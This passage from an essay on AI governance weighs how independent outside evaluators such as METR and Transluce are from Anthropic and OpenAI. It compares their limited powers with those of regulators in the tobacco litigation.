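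People disagree about how much trust METR deserves. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, noting that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and acknowledges strong social ties between its employees and those of AI companies. Professional rules would probably bar an accountant with such ties from auditing the company. But METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, and its November reports included things that a captured evaluator would have had reason to leave out, such as that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold.

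OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme as a step forward but argues that it falls short of a pledge Sam Altman made in September. He also thinks that the role of Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But Transluce, unlike the tobacco council's scientists, will give its complete findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

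Gyges's stronger point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Both companies have also signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

The evaluators also have no power over what companies tell the public. METR could suggest that "roughly two" would have been a better description than "not yet by a factor of 2", but it could not make Anthropic publish a correction. Judge Kessler could order the cigarette companies to correct their statements, though the corrections did not reach cigarette packs until 2018.
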